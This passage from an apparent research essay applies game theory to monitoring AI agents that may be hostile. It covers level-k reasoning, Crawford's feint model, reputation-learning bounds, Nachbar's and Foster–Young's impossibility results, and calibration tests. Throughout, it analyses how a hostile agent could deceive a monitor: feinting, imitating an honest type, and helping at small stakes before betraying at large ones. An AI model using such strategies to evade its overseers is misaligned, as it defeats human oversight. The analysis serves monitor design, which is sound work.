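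Defenders of the third view can also reply that a guess about payoffs is harder for the agent to manipulate than a belief about its type, because the monitor does not revise the guess after every good act. That is true only if the monitor bases the guess on something other than the agent's behaviour, such as the value of what the agent could steal or the damage it could do with its access. The value of stolen goods puts a rough ceiling on a thief's gain, but not on the gain of an agent with unknown aims, which may care about something the monitor has never thought to value.

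## Does reasoning one step further than the opponent work?

The case for deepening a monitor's model of its adversary assumes that whoever thinks further ahead has the advantage. Economists have tested this, first with people and more recently with language models, in games simple enough to show how many steps ahead each player thinks. The player who best estimates how far ahead the others will think usually does best, and is often not the one who thinks furthest ahead.

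### The guessing game

In the most widely used of these games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random average 50, and the level-k model puts them at level 0. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects 33s and picks 22, a level-3 player picks 15, and in general

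pick at level k = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

The picks shrink towards 0, which is the game's only equilibrium. If all players are fully rational and know this about one another, none can justify picking a higher number.

The level-k model has each player assume that all the others are exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) relaxed this in their cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, gives the usual formula for the share of opponents that a level-k player expects to find at level h:

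gₖ(h) = f(h) ÷ (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)), where f(h) = e^(−τ) × τʰ ÷ h!

Here f(h) is the share of all players at level h, which follows a Poisson distribution, and τ is the average level. The player leaves out its own level and all higher levels, then scales up the remaining shares so they add up to 1. If τ is 1.1, for example, 33% of players are at level 0 and 37% at level 1. A level-2 player therefore expects 48% of the others to be at level 0 and 52% at level 1. It expects an average pick of 41, so it picks 27.5.

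### How deeply people reason

When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, people's first picks averaged 36.73, which made 24.5 the winning number. The cognitive hierarchy model gives almost the same average if τ is about 1.1. With that value, players at each level would have done as follows:

| Level | Level-k pick | Distance from 24.5 | Cognitive hierarchy pick | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
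| 0 | 50 | 25.5 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 0.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 0.1 |

A level-k player who thinks four steps ahead does worse than one who thinks one step ahead, and picking 0, the equilibrium, is hardly better than picking 50. The cognitive hierarchy player keeps improving with depth, but only because it has the right value of τ, the average level it assumes for the other players. If it assumed an average of 3, then with unlimited depth it would pick about 16 and miss by 8.6, which is scarcely better than a level-1 player.

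The best depth of reasoning also depends on the group. If another group's picks averaged 22, the winning number would be 14.7. A level-3 pick of 14.8 would then be almost exact, though it was nearly 10 away from the winning number in Nagel's laboratory.

Research on other games suggests similar depths of reasoning. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), drawing on Stahl and Wilson (1995) and Camerer, Ho and Chong, puts most people at level 1 or 2, even when they have plenty of time and writing materials. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

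### How deeply language models reason

Language models tend to pick lower numbers than people do. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) repeated Nagel's experiment with several models, whose average picks ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, according to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. Against Nagel's players, the highest average would have come within 2.3 of the winning number, and the lowest would have missed it by almost 22. HSE University, which took part in the study, says the models play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to play more logically than people do.

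People in turn expect the models to be highly logical. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a paid laboratory experiment in which people picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked 0. Picking 0 is a good reply to a model that averages 2.80, but against one that averages 22.24, the winning number would be about 15.

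Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, including two versions of the guessing game. The models' scores for strategic depth were fairly similar, whichever company made them, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. If this holds more widely, a monitor may find it easier to estimate how well an AI system reasons than to predict what it will do with that ability.

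Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested small, older models from the Qwen 2.5 family. People's picks spread over several levels, but each model's picks clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model picked 44.4 almost every time. That is shallower than level 1 in the standard level-k model, which starts from 50, but a player who started from 100 and multiplied by two-thirds twice would also pick 44.4. An observer therefore has to know where a player's reasoning started to infer its depth from the player's choices.

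*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) separates the ability to calculate a reply from the ability to work out the opponent's level. It uses four games in which players at different levels make different moves. In one, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request, with a large bonus for requesting exactly 2 fewer than the other. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and so on. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The models either had a description of the opponent's level or had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made the right move, from the worst model to the best.

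| Game | Level described | Level inferred | Level inferred, counting near misses of one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting points | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| Similar game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| Auction in which the loser also pays | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Dividing a fixed sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

When the models had a description, they almost always calculated each step correctly, and their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, usually stopped one step short when it had to go beyond level 4. The inferred levels come from the most favourable condition, in which opponents rarely strayed from their best move. The models did worse when opponents were more erratic.

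An error of one level does little harm in the guessing game. Between enemies, it can turn the right decision into the wrong one.

### Free messages between enemies

Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, studied such a case in a model that appeared in its final form in 2003. It is based on the Allies' choice of where to land in France in 1944, which they disguised with a deception plan called Operation Fortitude. A sender, the Allies, attacks either Calais or Normandy, and a receiver, the German command, defends one of the two. Each number is the sender's gain and the receiver's loss:

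| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | a | 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The value of a is greater than 1, because an unexpected attack was easier at Calais. The game is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

If both sides are rational, both have to randomise. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1 ÷ (1 + a), and the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability. The sender then gains a ÷ (1 + a) on average, wherever it attacks. If a is 1.4, the sender attacks Calais 42% of the time and gains 0.58 on average, and the receiver defends Calais 58% of the time.

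Suppose the sender can announce "Calais" or "Normandy" before it attacks. The message doesn't change the payoffs or bind the sender. If the receiver partly believes the message "Calais" and defends Calais 70% of the time, the sender can say "Calais", attack Normandy and gain 0.70 on average. If the receiver suspects a lie and defends Calais only 50% of the time, the sender can say "Calais", attack Calais and gain 1.4 × 0.50 = 0.70. Defending Calais at any rate other than the usual 58% lets the sender gain more, so a rational receiver ignores the message.

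The argument depends on the two sides having opposite interests. If the receiver thinks the sender may be a friend, the message can carry information, and an enemy can exploit that. Crawford points to a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel in which an enemy builds a reputation as a friend over repeated dealings and eventually uses it to deceive the receiver. Most monitors face this situation, since the agent may well be honest.

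### Liars, truth-tellers, believers and inverters

In the standard analysis, lies have no effect. Crawford wanted to explain why people lie to their enemies and sometimes succeed, so he added players who follow fixed habits. These habits come from the level-k model, which starts with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the sender.

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Says "Calais", attacks Calais | Believes the message |
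| 1 | Says "Normandy", attacks Calais, to fool a believer | Does the opposite, to catch a level-1 liar |
| 2 | Says "Calais", attacks Calais, to fool an inverter | Believes, because level-2 senders tell the truth |
| 3 | Says "Normandy", attacks Calais, to fool a believer | Does the opposite, to catch a level-3 liar |

Senders at odd levels lie, and those at even levels tell the truth. Receivers at odd levels invert the message, and those at even levels believe it. All the habitual senders attack Calais because attacking there is worth more if the message works.

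In this game, a level-2 receiver facing a level-2 sender believes the message, defends Calais and loses nothing. A level-0 receiver, which believes every message, does equally well. A level-1 receiver inverts the message, defends Normandy and loses 1.4. A level-3 receiver, which reasons one step further than the sender, makes the same choice and loses the same amount.

### A feint at Calais

Crawford's model also contains rational players on both sides. They know how common each type is but not which type they are facing, and they choose the best response to the whole mixture.

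Suppose a is 1.4 and believers are three times as common as inverters. Let 45% of receivers be believers, 15% inverters and 40% rational, and suppose for now that the rational ones always defend Calais. A rational sender has two plans worth considering:

- It can say "Normandy" and attack Calais. This fools only the believers, for a gain of 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63.
- It can say "Calais" and attack Normandy. This finds both the believers and the rational receivers at Calais, for a gain of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

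The second plan is the feint that the Allies used. It is better when 1.4 times the share of believers, plus the share of inverters, is less than 1. If there are three believers for every inverter, believers must make up less than about 58% of receivers. For example, with 60% believers, 20% inverters and 20% rational receivers, attacking Calais would gain 0.84 and the feint 0.80.

The rational receiver can work all this out but still defends Calais. Suppose also that 60% of senders habitually lie, 20% habitually tell the truth and 20% are rational. A "Normandy" message comes from a liar, who will attack Calais. A "Calais" message is equally likely to come from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a rational sender, who will attack Normandy. Defending Calais then loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Defending Normandy loses 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, because an attack on an undefended Calais does more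 damage. The receiver therefore defends Calais after either message, even though it knows that some senders are feinting.

This stops working when rational senders become too common. If they made up 30% of senders and liars still outnumbered truth-tellers by three to one, 63% of the "Calais" messages would be feints. Defending Calais would lose 0.63 and defending Normandy only 0.52, so the receiver would switch to Normandy and the feint would fail. The limit is about 26%. Below it, every type has a predictable result:

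| | Share | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual liar | 60% of senders | +0.63 |
| Habitual truth-teller | 20% of senders | +0.21 |
| Rational sender | 20% of senders | +0.85 |
| Believer | 45% of receivers | −1.04 |
| Inverter | 15% of receivers | −0.28 |
| Rational receiver | 40% of receivers | −0.20 |

If everyone were rational, senders would gain 0.58 and receivers would lose 0.58. Here, rational players on both sides do much better than that, at the expense of players who are not rational. The rational receiver does not detect any lies. It guards the target where an attack would hurt most and accepts a smaller loss elsewhere. A monitor could do the same by guarding against the most damaging actions an agent could take.

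Crawford chose the three-to-one ratios as an illustration and did not measure them, and the result is sensitive to them. If liars outnumbered truth-tellers by ten to one, the limit on rational senders would fall from 26% to 11%, because a rational sender that says "Calais" is posing as a truth-teller and needs enough real ones to hide among.

### Feints that depend on noise

The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee explain feints without assuming that anyone is naive. In their model, as Crawford summarises it, an attacker divides a fixed force between two sites and attacks one of them. The defender sees a noisy signal of this division before dividing its own force. Both sides are rational, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Unlike sending a false message, feinting leaves fewer troops for the real attack, because the attacker must send some to the other site. In equilibrium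 the attacker always feints to some extent, and some of the feints succeed.

The attacker's behaviour depends on how good the signal is. If the signal is poor, the attacker puts most of its force at one site, chosen at random, and the defender sends everything to the site that looks more likely to be attacked. If the signal is good, the attacker also randomises how it divides its force, so that the defender no longer learns anything from the signal. The attacker sometimes attacks the site where it has the smaller force.

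A clearer signal hurts the attacker in the first case but helps it in the second, so better sensors can sometimes benefit the agent they are monitoring.

Crawford has three objections to this as an account of Fortitude. First, faking an invasion force took few resources compared with assembling a real one, so it was more like a message that takes none to send. Second, the model treats the two sites as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy instead of the reverse. Third, its equilibrium depends delicately on the exact quality of the signal and on each side's confidence that the other is rational, which is a demanding requirement for a situation that arises only once. Crawford's own model requires only the payoffs and the rough share of each type of player, which he argues players could learn from many loosely similar conflicts. That is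 plausible for generals, but a monitor watching a new kind of AI system has few earlier cases to learn from.

### How good the estimate has to be

A receiver can limit its losses without knowing anything about the sender. If it ignores the message and defends Calais 58% of the time, it loses 0.58 on average wherever the sender attacks. Reasoning about the sender is worthwhile only if it lowers that average loss.

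A receiver that tries to match the level of each habitual sender loses 1.4 whenever it mistakes an odd level for an even one or the reverse. To do better than 0.58, it has to tell odd from even correctly more than 58% of the time. Zhang and Sarkar's models would have easily met that threshold in the points game, where they played at the right level in more than 80% of trials. But in the auction they were exactly one level off in 64–72% of trials. An error of one level always confuses odd with even, so a receiver that made the same errors in Crawford's game would do worse than one that guessed at random.

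The rational receiver always defends Calais rather than trying to match the sender's level of reasoning. Its loss equals the share of senders that attack Normandy. In the example that share is 20%, so its loss is 0.38 lower than if it randomised. If it had misjudged the population, and every sender was rational and expected it to defend Calais, it would lose 1 every time, 0.42 more than if it randomised.

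Designers of defences sometimes assume a level of reasoning without evidence for it. *Bounded Reasoning* places a human defender one level above an automated attacker, and acknowledges that this ranking is an assumption. Copying it would be risky for a monitor, because an agent can hide how deeply it reasons, as the greedy sender in the ultimatum game did by posing as random.

### When both sides are sophisticated

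As rational players become more common, they have fewer habitual players to exploit. Crawford shows that when both sides have enough rational players, those players randomise in a way that cancels out the gains from fooling anyone. Every type then expects the same result as in the standard analysis, 0.58, so the believer does no worse than the rational receiver. When a is 1.4, this requires at least 58% of senders to be rational, because habitual senders always attack Calais and enough others have to attack Normandy to balance them. Crawford suggests that populations will drift towards this point, since rational types multiply only while they have an advantage.

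A monitor that expects a sophisticated agent should therefore not count on out-thinking the agent. The monitor can get the same result by randomising with the right probabilities, as in the inspection game in the previous section.

Randomising is hard for language models. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game related to Crawford's, in which one of the player's two options carried a prize that rose from two to eight times a base amount. In equilibrium the player should still choose each option half the time, because any other split would let the opponent predict its choice. At the highest prize, the models chose the better-paid option in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment. Several models worked out the correct probabilities in their written reasoning and then picked one option anyway. An opponent that knows this habit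 can exploit it, however deeply the model has reasoned.

Foster then gave the models a random-number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most rounds, and an opponent could no longer reliably profit from them. The other four used it less consistently or chose the wrong probabilities, and an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than it should. In a separate task where the instructions stated the probabilities, all six models came within about 3 percentage points of them on average with the generator, compared with 15 to 19 points without it. A monitor built on a language model should therefore receive both the inspection rate and the random numbers from outside the model.

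## Can a monitor learn what a strategic agent is from its behaviour?

A monitor that cannot count on out-thinking an agent may still be able to learn about it by watching. Probability theory shows that if the monitor's prior gives any weight to the agent's actual strategy, the total error in its forecasts is limited, however long it watches. But this limit applies to forecasts of behaviour, and a hostile agent can be easy to forecast until it attacks.

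### The limit on total error

Suppose the monitor's prior covers many possible strategies, each a full plan of how an agent would act and react, and gives weight w to the true one. Before each round the monitor forecasts the agent's next action by averaging over the strategies according to its current belief. If p is the true probability of each action and q is the forecast, the relative entropy of the forecast is

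d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) ÷ q(x)]

This is zero for a perfect forecast and large when the monitor gives little probability to something that often happens. Its unit is the nat, because it uses natural logarithms. Over any number of rounds,

expected total of d(p‖q) ≤ ln(1 ÷ w)

If w is 1%, the total is at most 4.6 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, a forecast that misjudges the probability of some event by v has a relative entropy of at least 2v². A forecast that is off by 0.5 or more therefore adds at least 0.5 nats to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about nine.

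| Prior weight on the true strategy | Limit on total error | Expected rounds with a forecast off by half or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | at most 4.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | at most 9.2 |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | at most 28 |
| Zero | none | no limit |

The proof first bounds the error for a whole sequence of actions. The monitor's forecast is an average that includes the true strategy with weight w, so it gives every sequence at least w times its true probability. The ratio p ÷ q of true to forecast probability is therefore at most 1 ÷ w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1 ÷ w). By the chain rule for relative entropy, the error for the whole sequence equals the sum of the expected errors in each round, so that sum is also at most ln(1 ÷ w).

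Suppose an agent always behaves well. Each time the monitor gives good behaviour a probability of 50% or less and then sees it, its belief that the agent always behaves well at least doubles. If that belief starts at 1%, this can happen at most six times, because six doublings take it to at least 64% and a seventh would take it past 100%.

The result comes from research on "merging of opinions", which studies when people with different priors come to agree as they see the same evidence. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the idea to games, showing that players whose priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning some weight on the others' actual strategies, learn to predict one another and end up playing close to an equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already used a related argument to study reputation, and Sylvain Sorin connected the two lines of work in 1999. Gossner (2011),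 in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced the version based on relative entropy, and the short proof above follows Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. The idea also applies outside games. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, derive a similar bound for anyone who observes a process with the wrong model.

Small errors can last much longer than large ones. If an agent misbehaves 2% of the time and the monitor expects 1%, each round adds about 0.004 nats. With w at 1%, the limit therefore allows almost 1,200 such rounds. This matters if the monitor uses a 1% threshold to decide whether to inspect.

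### Predicting an agent without learning its type

Economists have mostly used this result to show how much an agent can gain by building a reputation. In Mailath and Samuelson's main example, a firm serves one customer after another and chooses high or low effort each time. Customers buy a customised product if they expect high effort and a standard one if they do not. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer buys the customised product and 0 if the customer buys the standard one, while low effort earns it 3 and 1 respectively. In a single sale, the firm therefore chooses low effort. The customer expects this and buys the standard product, so the firm earns 1.

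Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a type that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate that type. If it does, the doubling argument implies that at most six customers will buy the standard product and all the others will buy the customised one. If the firm values each sale 1% less than the one before, it can count on an average of about 1.9 per sale instead of 1.

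The theorem that guarantees learning therefore also guarantees that a masquerade will be believed. Customers correctly forecast high effort, since the firm makes a high effort every time, but they still don't know whether it is the committed type or an imitator. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the game has equilibria in which both types make a high effort forever and customers never find out which type they face.

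Noise can help the observer. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that if customers see only an imperfect signal of a firm's effort, an ordinary firm's false reputation eventually disappears. Customers who are nearly sure of the firm blame a bad signal on luck, so the firm takes the opportunity to make low effort occasionally. Its record becomes slightly worse as a result, and customers eventually learn what kind of firm it is. The proof requires that any signal can occur by chance, that long records reveal the average effort, and that the firm would gain by deviating. A monitor could expect to detect an agent that repeatedly steals small amounts this way, but not one that waits to steal something large.

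An observer also has to give the agent a chance to act. In another of their examples, customers first decide whether to buy, and see the firm's effort only if they do. The guarantee then fails completely, because customers who start out suspicious may never buy and so never learn they were wrong.

A monitor can also be forced to act before it has learned enough about the agent. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025) model an attacker that crosses a grid using a private, simplified map, detailed in some regions and coarse in others. The defender watches the first part of the journey and must then place a barrier, ideally where the attacker's map is coarse. In simulations, the attacker randomised its route to keep the defender unsure of the map, but only when this improved its own results. Further observation might have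 identified the map, but the defender had to place the barrier first.

### One error that matters

A limit on total error does not prevent a single disastrous error. Suppose honest agents never misbehave, 10% of agents are hostile, and each hostile agent strikes once, in a round that is equally likely to be any of the first 100. If the monitor's prior matches these assumptions, it gives a weight of 0.1% to an agent that strikes in round 50, so its total error against that agent can be at most ln(1,000), or 6.91 nats.

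Over the first 49 rounds, the monitor's errors add up to 0.05 nats. Just before round 50, it assigns a probability of 0.105% to a strike. The strike adds 6.86 nats, bringing the total to 6.91. Although the monitor has the right type on its list and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, it identifies the agent's type only after the strike. It makes no errors after that.

Relative entropy measures surprise but not damage, so the monitor has to account for damage separately. If the chance of a strike in round 50 is 0.105% and an inspection loses the monitor 1 unit, it should inspect only if a strike would lose it more than about 950 units. If the possible loss is that large, it should inspect even though it has seen nothing suspicious and its forecasts have been almost perfect. This limit applies to every real monitor, however well it learns.

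Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of zero, so nothing limits a monitor's total error against a strategy that it initially gave no weight. A monitor could try to avoid zeros by spreading its prior over all computer programs and halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Its total error against an agent that follows a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, would then be at most 693 nats. That limit allows nearly 1,400 rounds in which the forecast probabilities are off by 0.5. For an agent whose shortest description fills a gigabyte, the limit would allow 11 billion such rounds. This prior therefore offers little protection on any useful timescale, and nobody could compute it exactly.

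### Small stakes, then large ones

Agents choose when to strike based on what they stand to gain. Crawford's example of an enemy that first acts as a friend comes from *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), which describes when an agent gains by exploiting its reputation for being useful.

A two-round example shows the main calculation. In each round, the monitor decides whether to trust the agent. An honest agent always helps, and the monitor gains the amount at stake. A hostile agent can help or betray, and its payoff is the negative of the monitor's. The stake is 1 unit in the first round and S in the second.

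| Plan of a hostile agent that the monitor trusts | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betray at once | +1 | 0 (no longer trusted) | 1 |
| Help, then betray | −1 | +S | S − 1 |

The hostile agent helps first if S is greater than 2. Suppose S is 10 and the monitor believes there is a 60% chance that the agent is honest. Every hostile agent then helps in the first round, so the monitor learns nothing. It is still right to trust the agent in the second round, because it has a 60% chance of gaining 10 from an honest agent and a 40% chance of losing 10 to a hostile one, an average gain of 2.

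If the monitor instead starts with a 40% probability that the agent is honest, the first round partly separates honest agents from hostile ones. If every hostile agent helped in the first round, the monitor would not trust an agent in the second. But if none did, help would prove honesty, so a hostile agent would gain by helping. In equilibrium, two-thirds of hostile agents help, so seeing help raises the probability of honesty from 40% to 50%. The monitor then trusts the agent one time in five, which makes a hostile agent indifferent between betraying at once and waiting.

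The monitor can make waiting to betray less attractive by raising the stakes gradually. If the monitor trusts the agent throughout and the stakes run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a hostile agent gains a net 1 unit whenever it betrays, because the final prize is only 1 unit more than it lost by helping earlier. If the stakes grow more slowly, the agent does best to betray at the start, when the monitor has least to lose. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) also finds, in a model of repeated advice, that stakes start small and rise over time when the possible conflict of interest is large.

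All this depends on a hostile agent giving something up when it behaves well. If it loses nothing by helping, any future increase in the stakes gives it a reason to wait, and it will wait until the stakes are highest. The patient agent in the ten-observation example loses nothing by helping. The same may be true of an AI system that does useful work, since nothing suggests that ordinary work is a burden to it.

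Judging agents by their record can also distort how honest agents behave. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but could be mistaken for someone biased. The adviser has a reason not to give true advice that a biased adviser would also give. If the adviser cares enough about looking unbiased, the advice carries no information.

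### Rational players who cannot predict each other

When the monitor and the agent are both learning about and responding to each other, the monitor may not even be able to write down a list of strategies that includes the agent's. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that for any forecasting rule there is an opponent that does the opposite of what it predicts. This opponent goes left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of 50% or less, and otherwise goes right, so the forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Since no rule can predict every opponent, the monitor needs some reason to think that its own opponent is one it can predict.

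The published version, Nachbar (1997), shows how hard it is to find such a reason when both players are rational. Suppose each player has a set of strategies that it considers plausible for the other and can learn to predict. Suppose also that these sets are "neutral". Roughly, this means that they don't favour either player or depend on the payoffs, and that they include both simple variations of their members, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped, and some strategies that don't randomise. One example is the set of all strategies that a program of limited size can carry out.

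In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. For any plausible strategy that does not randomise, some plausible strategy for the other player beats it in every round. The first strategy could be a player's best choice only if the player were so sure of not meeting the winning reply that it could not learn to predict that reply. So if a player can learn to predict all the plausible strategies, its own best choice is not among them. If both players reason this way, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

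The theorem covers endlessly repeated games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. For some of these games the players must also be impatient, but for matching pennies it holds at any degree of patience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised it. The theorem shows that prediction can fail, not that it usually will. A real monitor with far more computing power than the agent can avoid this failure by choosing a strategy too complicated for the agent's list while keeping the agent's strategy on its own list. The theorem is more worrying when the agent is as capable as the monitor.

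*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restrictions on how the players learn or what they initially believe. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day for prizes such as ice cream or chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Player A wants the coins to match, so if A predicts that B will show tails, A shows tails. But if B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise. A rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to it, and if tastes can take any value in a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

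The full theorem also allows for players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The payoffs include small random changes, and each player knows only the changes to its own. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

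This result depends heavily on the assumption that the players are perfectly rational. Real decision-makers often choose somewhat at random between options that are nearly equal, so it can be possible to predict how often they will pick each option, though not each choice, even without an exact tie. Foster and Young showed in 2003 that players who are only almost rational can come close to equilibrium most of the time. The problem also arises because each player can see the other's attempts to use a prediction. Foster and Young note that an outsider may still see regularities, such as heads coming up half the time. An auditor who studies the record without affecting the game is in a better position than a monitor whose every response gives the agent information.

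A monitor can also break the loop by committing to a policy. If it keeps adjusting to its own predictions of the agent, it will run into Foster and Young's problem. Announcing random audits at a rate high enough to deter the agent, and keeping to that rate, makes the agent easy to predict.

### A gap in every model of beliefs

Could the monitor at least use a model with room for every belief an agent might hold? Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found an obstacle in a statement about two players:

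Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Here, to "assume" something means to believe it and nothing that goes beyond it, so Bob has only one assumption. If Ann believes that assumption is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she should not consider it wrong. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she should consider it wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, much as in Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

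Brandenburger and Keisler prove this as a theorem. If players can reason about everything that can be said in the language used to describe the model, then there are statements they can think about but cannot assume, so the model leaves out some possible beliefs. Yet Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) describe it as standard practice in game theory to assume a "complete" set of types, one that contains all possible beliefs. The two claims are compatible because complete models exist if one restricts the statements that beliefs can be about.

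A practical monitor will probably never encounter this gap. It has a finite list of types, many of them crude, so it will give zero weight to thousands of ordinary strategies before it reaches one that it logically cannot include. The theorem mainly shows that no model can be rich enough to solve the problem completely.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether any large class of strategies contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Until 2016, researchers knew only small examples. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The class consists of players that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. Your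 best response to such a player has the same form, and the round in which you start to defect depends on your beliefs. But if you add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the class.

Leike and colleagues built a much larger class that avoids this. It contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the class. They give all players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "will this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?". The programs can also query the oracle, so a program could ask which output it is more likely to give, and then give the other. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers such a question at random. If it names each output half the time, the program gives each output half the time, which is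 consistent with the oracle's answers.

Randomness also stops the infinite regress of players simulating each other, which the I-POMDP handles by cutting off the hierarchy at a chosen level. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. They supplied the missing result that players who know the game and hold suitable beliefs over the class learn to predict one another, and that their play approaches an equilibrium.

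The negative theorems don't apply to this construction because it breaks their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a similar one that doesn't, but this class has randomising strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs can vary by arbitrary amounts, but here the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two options are exactly equal.

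A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. In a matching pennies example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. The second player could do better by responding to the pattern, but its prior belief is that any departure from heads will probably lead to zero reward for ever. It therefore never plays tails and never sees evidence against that belief.

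A player can explore an unknown game through Thompson sampling. The player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it now seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This produces enough experiments for play to approach an equilibrium. For a monitor, though, some experiments require trusting an agent that may be hostile. Thompson sampling only guarantees performance in the long run, and a monitor could suffer an irreversible loss before then.

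Nobody can build a reflective oracle. It can be approximated ever more closely, but without knowing how close the approximation is, and Wyeth and colleagues' construction needs all players to consult the same oracle. The result proves that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but doesn't give a monitor a usable method. Even with an oracle, the benefit would be modest. In repeated matching pennies between impatient players, each would learn that the other shows heads about half the time, but a player can choose by tossing its coin without knowing this.

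### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Calibration alone doesn't show whether a monitor has learned an agent's pattern of behaviour. A monitor is calibrated if, when it forecasts a 30% chance of something, that thing happens about 30% of the time, and likewise for its other forecasts. Suppose an agent behaves well with probability 90% on odd days and 10% on even days. A monitor that forecasts 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it has missed the pattern and its forecast is off by 40 percentage points every day.

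The weakness extends beyond this example. In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to any test that ends after a fixed number of rounds and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would have at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

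The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature would choose the outcomes, it could announce the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, there must then be a single randomized forecasting strategy that does equally well whatever nature does. The outcomes may depend on earlier forecasts but not on the forecaster's next random choice, so an agent that saw each forecast before acting could still do the opposite of what was forecast.

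These theorems apply both to anyone who trusts a monitor because of its record on a single test and to a monitor that asks an agent for forecasts to find out what the agent knows. The anomaly tests described earlier could still be useful, because they compare an agent's behaviour with fixed models instead of letting the agent announce a new forecast each round.

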